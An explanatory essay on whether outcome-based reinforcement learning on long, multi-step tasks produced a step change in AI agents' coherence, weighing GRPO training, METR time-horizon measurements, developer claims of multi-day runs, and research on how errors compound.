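# Whether reinforcement learning on long tasks caused a step change in AI coherence

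## How models are trained on whole tasks, and what would count as a step change

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Connected to tools, it becomes an agent that can run commands, edit files or search the web, read what comes back and choose its next action. In 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 had about an even chance of completing a software task that takes a skilled person four minutes. By February 2026 the leading agent had the same chance on a task that takes a skilled person around twelve hours. Between those dates, developers began to train models at scale with reinforcement learning, which lets a model attempt a whole task and rewards it for the result. Researchers disagree about how much of the change that training explains. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "a step change in coherence" means, because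 the phrase can mean several things and the usual chart does not separate them.

### From predicting text to finishing tasks

Training begins with pretraining. The network is given a passage from a very large body of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure then adjusts the network to give the actual next token a higher probability. After trillions of repetitions, the network has a lot of knowledge and some skill, since it is hard to predict the next line of a proof without some understanding of the proof. But the network doesn't take actions during pretraining. It always predicts from text that already exists, so it never has to continue from a mistake it made twenty lines earlier.

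Outcome-based reinforcement learning grades only the finished result. It starts from the base model, which here means the model before this stage of training, although developers have often taught it to follow instructions by then. The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced the best-documented algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO is the natural example to use because the leading American laboratories publish far less about their methods.

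One round goes like this. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, so that the attempts differ. A checker scores each attempt. In the plain version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) sets out, the checker compares the final answer with a known correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The procedure then computes an "advantage" for each attempt:

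Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of attempt i, and the mean and standard deviation are taken over the whole group. *OR Else* (2026) explains that an attempt's advantage is positive if it scored above the group's average and negative if it scored below. The update makes the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose the model tries a question four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.433. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If two attempts had succeeded, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a rare success gets a larger advantage than a common one. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes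 the extra weight this gives to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong as a bias. Some researchers remove it by not dividing by the standard deviation, but that also weakens the signal from questions the model nearly always fails, which may be the ones most worth learning from.

If all four attempts succeed, or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. So at any point in training, GRPO can reinforce only successes that the model already achieves occasionally. As the model improves, it may start to succeed occasionally at tasks it used to fail every time, and GRPO can then reinforce those successes too.

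To keep each update small, GRPO limits how much the training objective can improve from changing a token's probability in one update, and it penalises drift from a reference copy of the model. Its predecessor, PPO, also needed a second network of similar size to estimate how well an attempt was going. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

DeepSeek first tried the method in a modest experiment with about 144,000 maths questions. The model made 64 attempts at each question, with a limit of 1,024 tokens per attempt, and a learned reward model scored the results. DeepSeek began using an exact checker later. Accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose from 46.8% to 51.7%. The company later used the method at larger scale to train DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, which is a model that has learned through reinforcement learning to write out a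 long chain of thought before it answers.

### When the task takes hundreds of actions

A model writes a maths answer in one uninterrupted piece, but fixing a bug in a large program takes many steps. The agent reads a file, runs the tests, gets an error message, edits something and runs the tests again, perhaps several hundred times before it stops. The full record of its thoughts, actions and observations is called a trajectory. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) shows how GRPO can be applied to whole trajectories. The model produces a group of them for the same task, each receives a single reward of 0 or 1 at the end, and the advantage is calculated as before. The update applies only to the tokens the model wrote, not to what the tools returned.

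In whole-task training, the agent learns from situations that its own earlier actions created. If it breaks the program at step 40, step 41 starts from a broken program, and the agent earns the reward only if it goes on to repair the damage. Pretraining does not directly reward this kind of recovery. This is the main reason to expect whole-task training to help agents stay on course, beyond making them more competent in general.

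The weak point is credit assignment, which means working out which actions in a long trajectory led to the final reward. Plain GRPO does not do this. In a trajectory of 300 actions with 200 tokens each, all 60,000 tokens get the same success-or-failure signal, which carries at most one bit of information. If the run succeeds, a mistake at step 40 is reinforced as much as its repair at step 55. Over many attempts, the effect of useless actions should average out because they appear in failures as well as successes, but the averaging gets slower as trajectories lengthen.

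Yin and colleagues tried to assign credit to individual turns more precisely. They had the model cite the earlier turns it had relied on, then adjusted each cited turn's weight according to whether similar turns appeared in successful or failed attempts. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of multi-step search questions, this beat the strongest rival training method by 8.5 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters and by 5.6 points for one with 32 billion. The test set had 83 questions, so the gaps are about seven questions and five. More precise credit probably helps, but the test is too small to determine how much.

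Long trajectories also exceed the context window, the limit on how much text a model can take in at once. With compaction, the model writes a summary when the text passes a threshold, the software discards the full history, and the work continues from the summary. In Yin and colleagues' set-up, the summary's tokens receive the same advantage as the rest of the trajectory, so training also shapes what the model includes in the summary. Their complete recipe raised the smaller model's score by 37.0 points over the untrained version. But the untrained model ran without compaction, so the gain combines the effects of training and software. Much of the evidence on long tasks is hard to interpret for the same reason.

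### What coherence is

Coherence means keeping actions directed at one goal over many steps, including after errors and distractions. The field has no agreed test for it. David Rein, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, came close to a working account in an interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*. Rein was puzzled that models could solve olympiad maths problems that very few people can, yet often failed at jobs only slightly harder than booking a flight. Rein wanted to set aside expertise and look at something like the number of actions a task requires, but admitted that the idea is "mushy".

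Tests of coherence need to separate it from knowledge, as one of METR's own tasks shows. The task is to find a collision (two inputs that produce the same output) in a modified version of an old hashing algorithm. It takes people a long time, largely because they have to know which published attacks apply. An agent that fails may have stayed coherent throughout but not known enough.

Skill at individual steps is also distinct from the ability to keep track of a goal. In a January note on the limits of its measurements, METR (2026) reported that the tasks models can handle are 40 to 100 times shorter in visual computer use than in software, partly because of poor perception. A model can keep misreading the screen without losing track of its goal. A model that makes fewer mistakes per step will also get through longer tasks, even if it keeps track of its goal no better than before.

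Running time is the easiest of these to confuse with coherence, but an agent can run for thirty hours on work that needs little coherence. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of solving a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row, which is not a thousand-hour task because a thousand people could do one each. A properly long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. Agents are also typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person five hours may take an agent only one or two.

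### The time horizon

The standard yardstick is the time horizon: the length of task, in human working time, at which a fitted curve gives a model a stated chance of success, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced it. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. The easy end includes picking the shell script out of four file names (3 seconds). A script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes, and speeding up a trading simulator with custom graphics-chip code takes eight hours. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became the task's length. Agents then attempted the same tasks, and the team fitted a curve to each model's successes and failures. In METR's notation the curve is

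P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) is one half. The horizon for any other success probability p is h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR put the 50% horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 137 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons are roughly five times shorter than 50% horizons, which would put GPT-5's 80% horizon at about 27 minutes. Setting (1/4)^(1/β) equal to 1/5 gives β = ln 4 / ln 5 ≈ 0.86. For a four-hour task, ln 137 − ln 240 is about −0.56. Multiplying by 0.86 gives −0.48, and σ(−0.48) is about 0.38, so GPT-5 should complete about 38% of four-hour tasks. The same curve gives 67% at one hour and 25%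 at eight, a gradual decline with no sharp drop at the 50% horizon.

A 50% chance of success at a given task length can be an average over tasks the model reliably completes and tasks it reliably fails. METR reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. Repeated runs of one model on one task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, while the ordinary curve with independent runs predicts about 60%.

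That consistency makes the horizon harder to interpret as a measure of how long agents can stay on track. If agents failed mainly by losing track at random, their results on a given task should vary more from run to run. Results seem to depend a good deal on the particular task, for instance on whether it requires knowledge the model lacks. Kwa and colleagues attributed the rise in horizons mainly to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Adapting to mistakes is part of coherence, but reasoning and tool use mostly are not, and the horizon measures their combined effect.

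### From o1-preview to late 2026

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, in September 2024. DeepSeek published R1 in January 2025 and described how it was trained. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet at about 50 minutes. They also reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, possibly faster in 2024. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August, as developers extended reinforcement learning from self-contained problems to multi-step work with tools.

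In November 2025 METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and said the result was on trend. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4 hours 49 minutes soon afterwards. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By March she had joined METR, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) conceded that this guess looked much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached around 12 hours in February. The interval on that estimate was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had few tasks long enough to be difficult for the model.

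When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, its page carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next update came in November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title also says they are getting harder to measure. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and models remained weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

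### Jumps, slopes and artefacts

The usual chart plots horizons on a logarithmic scale against release dates, so steady doubling appears as a straight line. Either a jump in level or a steeper slope would count as a step change. A jump raises the line once without changing its slope. If horizons quadrupled overnight and then kept doubling every seven months, the field would move fourteen months ahead of the old trend and stay fourteen months ahead. A steeper slope means a shorter doubling time, so the lead over the old trend keeps growing. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four, horizons would be 1.6 times the old trend after six months, 2.4 times after a year and almost six times after two years. A jump would suggest that a technique produced a single gain, while a steeper slope would suggest that it will keep producing gains for as long as developers can keep expanding it.

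Early on, the two are very hard to tell apart. METR estimates that the historical error on a single model's horizon is about a factor of two in each direction, and more for recent models. A lead of 1.6 times is smaller than that error.

METR's chart can also bend for reasons that have little to do with the models. METR assumes that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian instead estimated the difficulty of each task length from the data, and found almost no rise between 2 and 30 minutes. A small improvement can therefore move a model from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one, while the same tenfold step from 30 minutes to five hours takes a much larger improvement. The frontier crossed this flat stretch between GPT-4, at 4 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at about 50, and large-scale reinforcement learning arrived during that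 crossing. When Nguyen and Fithian plotted a general ability score for each model, without converting it into minutes, the trend almost matched METR's original chart. The chart therefore holds up well as a measure of general ability, but taking the minutes literally overstates the gains of those years.

Other distortions come from fitting the curve. METR refitted the curve for Opus 4.6 to altered data in which the model had passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this record was better than the real one, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because a curve that doesn't have to fit failures on easy tasks can drop more steeply. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the same model's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

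Such choices seem to affect individual models' time horizons more than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied how human completion times were treated and found that doubling times changed by less than 10%, while a systematic error in those times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3. One untested possibility is that METR's stronger professionals tended to get the harder tasks, which could also bias the doubling time.

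The distortion most relevant to reinforcement learning, and the hardest to remove, arises because METR's tasks and developers' training tasks both need automatic scoring. METR acknowledges that anything a program can grade can become a training environment. This makes it hard to build a test that does not overstate the models' abilities at least a little. If reinforcement learning helped mainly with work that resembles the test, the chart would show a real break in the trend that would not appear in most ordinary work.

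The answer matters for risk because an agent that consistently pursues a bad goal for days could do much more harm than one that drifts from it. If training on outcomes can produce that consistency abruptly, developers and governments will have less warning than if it developed gradually.

There are three competing views of how models became more coherent on long tasks. The first, which some developers' own claims support, is that training on whole tasks produced a new kind of agent. The second is that small, steady gains in reliability add up to the ability to complete long tasks, with no sudden jump. The third is that most of the improvement came from outside this training, through longer thinking at the time of use and better scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools, manages its memory and runs its loop of actions.

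## The view that training on whole tasks produced a new kind of agent

The case for a change in kind begins with what a model can't learn by imitation. *Kimi-Researcher* (2025), which introduced a web research agent from Moonshot AI, the maker of the Chinese Kimi models, compared end-to-end reinforcement learning with two older methods. In the first, a developer builds a fixed workflow around a model, but has to revise it by hand whenever the model or the environment changes. In the second, the developer trains the model to copy demonstrations of people doing the work. Good demonstrations of long tasks are hard to collect, though, and a model that has copied people using one version of a tool performs badly when the tool changes. In end-to-end reinforcement learning, Moonshot wrote, the agent "explores a large number of possible strategies", earns a reward for correct solutions and learns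 from the full trajectory.

Demonstrations have another weakness, which matters more for coherence. Experts rarely make the mistakes that a half-trained agent makes, so their demonstrations contain few examples of recovering from them. An agent that has only copied experts does well while its situation resembles theirs. After its first bad mistake, it is in a situation the demonstrations don't cover, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too, and the errors accumulate. Pretraining data has a milder version of this gap. Bug reports and forum threads show people fixing mistakes, but those mistakes are not the agent's own, and finished proofs and published patches usually leave out the failed attempts.

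Learning to recover from mistakes could greatly improve an agent's performance on long tasks. If an agent makes a serious mistake in 1% of its actions and never repairs one, its chance of getting through 300 actions is about 5%. If it makes mistakes just as often but repairs nine out of ten, the chance rises to about 74%. The calculation would be the same if recovery improved gradually with each new model, so it supports a large effect more than a sudden one.

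Training can produce the repair habits without anyone specifying them in advance. The grader checks only the result, but attempts in which the model happens to test its work, or to try another approach after a failure, succeed more often, so training makes those habits more common. According to ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026), the coding-model company Poolside says persistence, verification and backtracking let its Laguna S model compete with models ten times larger. If that is right, it considerably strengthens this view, because larger pretraining is the obvious alternative explanation for better agents. But Poolside was comparing finished models, which differ in much besides their habits.

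### Claims that come with a comparison

OpenAI made an early and prominent version of the claim in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), when it released o1-preview. OpenAI wrote that, through reinforcement learning, o1 "learns to recognize and correct its mistakes" and to try a different approach when the current one isn't working. On AIME, a qualifying exam for the US mathematics olympiad, the earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem.

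OpenAI did not say that o1 started from GPT-4o, and it gave o1 the maximum thinking time, so comparing the two models isn't quite a before-and-after test of the training. OpenAI also reported that accuracy improved smoothly with the logarithm of training computation. This is some evidence against a new kind of agent, but users could still see a sudden improvement if a developer increased training computation a hundredfold between two releases. A larger problem is that o1's results came from exams and programming contests. They show that the model can catch its mistakes within a chain of thought, but they don't show whether it can keep a software project on course for a day.

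An unpublished experiment from 2023 complicates this account. Ross Taylor and Chengxi Taylor of the London company General Reasoning described it in a 2026 talk, *Scaling to Long Horizons*. Ross Taylor's team at Meta had tried a similar method on Llama 2, an open-weight model. The team continued Llama 2's pretraining on mathematics and science, then applied reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The resulting model beat GPT-4 on the MATH benchmark, but it did not learn to backtrack and did no better when it had longer to think.

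Ross Taylor was surprised when DeepSeek-R1 showed both behaviours in 2025. He attributed the difference to a better base model, a longer context window and more reinforcement learning on a more diverse set of prompts. Llama 2 had a context window of only 4,096 tokens, which left little room to revise an answer. So training on outcomes doesn't produce persistence by itself. Supporters of this view can argue that the other factors were necessary but that reinforcement learning then used them to produce a new kind of agent. Sceptics can reply that most of the improvement came from better pretraining. Taylor's recollection can't settle the question, because all of these factors changed at once.

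Moonshot published the clearest before-and-after comparison from a developer. Its agent, Kimi-Researcher, rose from 8.6% to 26.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects. Moonshot attributed this large gain "almost entirely" to end-to-end reinforcement learning. It did not say whether the model had the same tools and memory management when it scored 8.6%, so some of the gain may have come from that software. The tasks were also shorter than those in later claims. The agent took an average of 23 reasoning steps per task and visited more than 200 web pages.

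Moonshot did find one link between training and longer work. Without memory management, the agent could fill its context window within ten rounds of searching and reading. Moonshot added software that let the agent keep important information and discard the rest, which extended single attempts past 50 rounds. In an early test, a model trained with that software used 30% more rounds than one trained without it and performed better. The training and the software seem to have worked together, and the test doesn't separate their effects.

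Academic work provides similar evidence. In *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent, ASearcher, by the same general method. To get their best results, which beat Kimi-Researcher and OpenAI's Deep Research, they also used a second model to write summaries and combined the answers from 16 parallel attempts. Those additions required no further training of the agent, so reinforcement learning alone achieved less than these scores suggest.

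OpenAI has made the most direct claim about training for long work. *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the coding model as OpenAI's first "natively trained to operate across multiple context windows", through compaction. OpenAI said the model had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests, and that it would "persistently iterate", fix failing tests and eventually deliver a working result. OpenAI gave no details of those tasks, as The Decoder pointed out in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours*.

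OpenAI did publish scores comparing the new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.1-Codex. The score rose from 73.7% to 77.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs in open-source software, and from 66.3% to 79.9% on SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs. But OpenAI ran the new model at a higher reasoning effort, which gives it longer to think. With both models at medium effort, the new one still scored higher on SWE-bench Verified and used 30% fewer thinking tokens, so longer thinking can't explain all of the improvement. Even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training across context windows, because OpenAI had also updated the underlying reasoning model, and people who credit scaffolds can argue that compaction is part of the scaffold.

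### Runs of seven hours, thirty hours and several days

The claims that attracted the most attention are about running time, and most of them are anecdotes. In May 2025, Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude 4* that Claude Opus 4 could work continuously for several hours on tasks that took thousands of steps. Its main example was from the Japanese company Rakuten, where the model spent seven hours refactoring an open-source project (reorganising the code without changing what it does). The claim became stronger as it was repeated. Yusuke Kaji, Rakuten's general manager for AI, had written "nearly seven hours" in a testimonial for Anthropic, but Anthropic's announcement gave the figure as seven. By September, Fortune's *Anthropic releases Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) described seven hours as the longest that Opus 4 could operate on its own.

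Fortune was comparing it with a new record set by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic said in *Introducing Claude Sonnet 4.5* that it had seen the model stay focused for more than 30 hours on complex, multi-step tasks. It did not describe the tasks there, but told Fortune that the model had built an entire software application. Sean Ward, the chief executive of iGent AI, a start-up and Anthropic customer, gave a similar figure of "30+ hours of autonomous coding" in a launch testimonial quoted in *Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 Can Code Autonomously for 30+ Hours* (Crouse, 2025).

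Anthropic didn't credit reinforcement learning in either announcement. It credited "memory files", notes that Opus 4 learned to keep on disk, with improving the model's coherence on agent tasks. On the day it released Sonnet 4.5, it also released a memory tool and a feature for clearing out old context, which it said let agents run even longer. The announcements are therefore better evidence that runs got longer than of why they did. One customer reported that its error rate on an internal code-editing test fell from 9% with Sonnet 4 to zero with Sonnet 4.5, but this compares two finished models, so it can't separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of other changes between them.

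Moonshot had made the clearest case for training on trajectories, but its explanation changed with a later product. In *Introducing Kimi K2 Thinking*, released in November 2025, it said the model could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row without human help while "reasoning coherently across hundreds of steps". That is far more than Kimi-Researcher's 23 steps, even though the first figure is an upper limit and the second is an average. Moonshot presented this as a result of test-time scaling, which means letting the model think and act for longer when someone uses it.

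The claims of 2026 are bigger. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which it said was for days-long tasks that earlier models couldn't sustain. On its *Claude Fable* product page, Anthropic said the model could "work for days at a time" inside a scaffold such as Claude Code, its coding agent, planning in stages, delegating to sub-agents and checking its own work. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains*, the payments company Stripe said Fable had finished a migration in a 50-million-line codebase in one day that would have taken a full team more than two months.

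Two months of team time isn't necessarily one long task, though. A migration often consists of similar changes in thousands of places, and sub-agents can make many of them in parallel. METR's page on time horizons counts work that divides this easily as many short tasks. Some parts of a migration do depend on one another, and a person or an agent has to keep the whole thing consistent, so Stripe's example probably involved some coherence, but it's hard to tell how much from the total time.

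*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported that the new models had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalising a proof means writing it in a language that a computer can check line by line. A formalised proof is much better evidence of finished work than running time alone, because the checker either accepts or rejects it. But here too, separate agents can prove different lemmas at the same time, so the elapsed time doesn't measure how long any one agent stayed coherent.

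In 2026, *Kimi K2.6 matches open Qwen3.6 Max and DeepSeek V4* reported that Moonshot had tested Kimi K2.6 on a large coding project, porting the code that runs a small language model to the programming language Zig. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported from METR's November update that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That week is human working time, so it can't be compared directly with Anthropic's "days at a time".

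People who work with the models every day also describe sudden improvements. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, called Fable 5 the biggest step up since Opus 4.5 the previous November, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. A user might feel a big step in November and another in June either because there were two discrete breakthroughs or because ability was doubling steadily and reached the public one release at a time.

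### Running time against time horizon

When Anthropic advertised a 30-hour running time for Sonnet 4.5, a forum commenter, tdko, doubted that the model's METR time horizon would come anywhere near 30 hours. The commenter pointed out that Opus 4 had a time horizon of only 1 hour 20 minutes despite its seven-hour run. METR soon estimated Sonnet 4.5's time horizon at 1 hour 53 minutes.

| Model | Continuous work claimed | METR's 50% horizon |
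|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | About 7 hours | 1 h 20 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | More than 30 hours | 1 h 53 min |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | More than 24 hours | 2 h 42 min |

The two measures don't move together. Between the two Claude models, the claimed running time more than quadrupled while the horizon rose by about 40%. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had the longest horizon of the three but a shorter claimed run than Sonnet 4.5.

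None of this makes the claims false. A running time is the agent's own time on the clock, usually in one successful attempt, while a horizon is in human working time. The fitted curve for Opus 4 shows how both figures can be true. Its 80% horizon was 20 minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon, which makes the slope β equal to 1. The formula for the chance of success then simplifies to

P(success) = h / (h + t)

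With h at 80 minutes, a task that takes a person seven hours has a success rate of 80 / 500, or 16%. If Opus 4 worked three times as fast as a person, a seven-hour run would get through 21 hours of human work, and the success rate on the curve for a task of that length is about 6%. But many people were trying the model. If customers attempted thirty such jobs, with independent results, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 84%. The threefold speed and the thirty attempts are only illustrative, and the curve is rough at lengths where METR had few tasks. Still, a model with an 80-minute horizon should occasionally succeed on a seven-hour run, and its developer would report that success in a launch announcement.

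Long runs can also have dull causes. The tests may be slow, or the agent may keep redoing the same work. A better agent might finish the job sooner and so have a shorter run to advertise. Moonshot actually trained Kimi-Researcher to prefer short attempts. It gave step i of a successful attempt the reward

r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the reward for the final result, T is the number of steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Moonshot didn't publish γ, but with a value of 0.95, the first action in a 20-step success would earn 0.38 of the full reward and the first action in a 40-step success only 0.14. A developer that rewards its agent this way clearly doesn't regard running time as an achievement in itself.

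Developers could fairly reply that METR's time horizon doesn't measure endurance either. METR agrees that it measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone. A model that fails a two-hour task because it lacks specialist knowledge may still refactor code for a whole day, since it can do each part and the challenge is to keep going. On this reading, the long runs show persistence that METR's test largely misses.

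I think the reply works as a defence of the claims, but it leaves them weak as evidence.

If endurance is a separate ability, a developer can demonstrate it only by reporting how many long runs it started, how many ended in usable work and how often a person had to step in. Anthropic and OpenAI published none of those figures for the seven-hour, 30-hour and 24-hour runs. Poor software on METR's side can't explain much of the gap, because METR picks a suitable scaffold for each model, sometimes the developer's own, and checks that the model had a large enough token budget.

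### What the developers are selling

All of these companies sell the models they were describing. Anthropic charges $40 per million tokens of output for Fable 5.2, so it earns more when a customer leaves an agent running for days than when a customer asks it a question. By November 2026 it also had new shareholders to satisfy, after what Newsroom America called a blockbuster stock-market listing. Many of the customers in the testimonials also have a commercial interest, since companies such as iGent sell products built on the models they praise.

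In one of the latest testimonials, an engineer at the software company Vercel said that Fable 5.2 took a few days to finish projects that had taken weeks with other models. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) sensibly noted that Anthropic had selected the testimonial, and suggested that engineering teams measure for themselves how long a change takes to get through review and how often someone has to redirect the agent.

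Franzen also highlighted a result from Anthropic's own technical documentation that counts against long runs. On FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a model's code is good enough to merge into a real project, Fable 5.2 cost an average of $6.72 per task at its "High" effort setting. At "Max", the average rose to $44.70, and the model scored lower than at the cheaper "Xhigh" setting.

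## The view that small, steady gains add up to long horizons

If one bad step can ruin a long task, a small drop in an agent's error rate lets it get much further. On the gradual view, this explains most of what looks like a new kind of agent. The models made slightly fewer mistakes with each release and fixed slightly more of them, as they had for years, and the tasks they could finish became much longer.

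### How errors compound

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, set out the basic arithmetic. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and a single error ruins the task. It gets through two steps with probability p × p, and through t steps with probability p^t. The task length H at which it succeeds half the time is the one where p^H = 0.5. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

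H = ln 0.5 / ln p

At 99% accuracy per step, H is 69 steps. At 99.5% it is 138, and at 99.9% it is 693. A gain of 0.9 percentage points therefore makes the feasible task ten times longer. When p is close to 1, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles H.

A test made of single steps would barely register any of this. Scores would rise only from 99% to 99.9%, and progress would seem to be running out, which is the illusion in the paper's title. Each doubling of length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last, from 99% to 99.5%, then to 99.75%. The later doublings aren't easier, though, because each still requires halving the remaining errors.

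Real agents also fix some of their mistakes. Suppose an agent repairs a share r of its errors before they do lasting damage. Only the unrepaired ones are fatal, so the effective failure rate per step is (1 − p)(1 − r), and the formula becomes

H = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))

Here is what happens when p stays at 99% and only the repair rate changes:

| Share of errors repaired | Task length at 50% success |
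|---|---|
| None | 69 steps |
| 50% | 138 steps |
| 60% | 173 steps |
| 70% | 231 steps |
| 80% | 346 steps |
| 90% | 693 steps |
| 99% | 6,931 steps |

Repairing half the errors doubles the task length, and repairing nine in ten multiplies it by ten. As the repair rate rises from 50% to 90% in steps of ten points, the length grows by 25%, then 33%, then 50%, then 100%. This steady improvement would curve upwards even on a logarithmic chart, and someone who saw only the chart could easily mistake the curve for a breakthrough.

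### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues tested how far models get through a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. They gave each model a list of 100 common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested open-weight Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and made them answer without writing out any reasoning.

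All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. The models could look up numbers or add pairs of them almost perfectly for long stretches, so the hard part was keeping the total up to date, which is a very simple form of coherence. Within each family, larger models did this for more turns without any new kind of training, which supports the gradual view.

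In another test, the team let models think and measured how many words they could total in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. The compounding formula, with 0.8 in place of 0.5, implies that GPT-5 got about 99.990% of steps right and Claude Sonnet 4 about 99.948%. If errors were independent, that difference of about 0.04 percentage points would be enough to explain the fivefold gap between the two models.

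But the errors weren't independent. In the turn-by-turn test, accuracy fell as the conversation went on. To find out whether the cause was the length of the text or the mistakes in it, the team rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the model's earlier answers wrong. The more errors they planted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and their explanation is that a model trained to predict likely text will tend to continue a record full of errors with more errors. When the history was correct, very large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 lost almost no accuracy as the text grew longer, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

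By contrast, the Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right.

This result fits poorly with the gradual view, because the weakness persisted in larger models but disappeared when the models used a way of thinking they had learned through reinforcement learning. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model aim at success rather than at a likely continuation of the text. If so, reinforcement learning could have removed a specific obstacle to long tasks, as the step-change view requires.

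They also offer a less dramatic explanation, which is that the software deleted the model's thinking from earlier turns, so the model may have approached each turn afresh. Models without thinking also did better when the team cut old turns from their context. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't fix the problem, but in that test the team had to leave the old reasoning in the history, because otherwise the models stopped reasoning. The two groups of models therefore differed in both their training and what their context contained. The Qwen3 models went back to copying their errors when thinking was switched off, so any benefit from the training seems to have come only through the thinking.

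### Mistakes in real agents

Keeping a running total is very different from working on a software project, where the agent chooses its own steps and can see when a test fails. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on more realistic tasks, with human labels for individual steps in the software and computer-use runs. In software engineering, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the rates were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning may explain some of the increase, but an agent that has broken something also faces a harder situation.

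Two other studies help separate these explanations. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became more likely to make a particular tool call after seeing it fail, and that 83% of the increase came from having the text of the call in the context, whatever the result. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) found that errors were associated with lower success in advanced closed models too, but cautions that difficult tasks may cause both.

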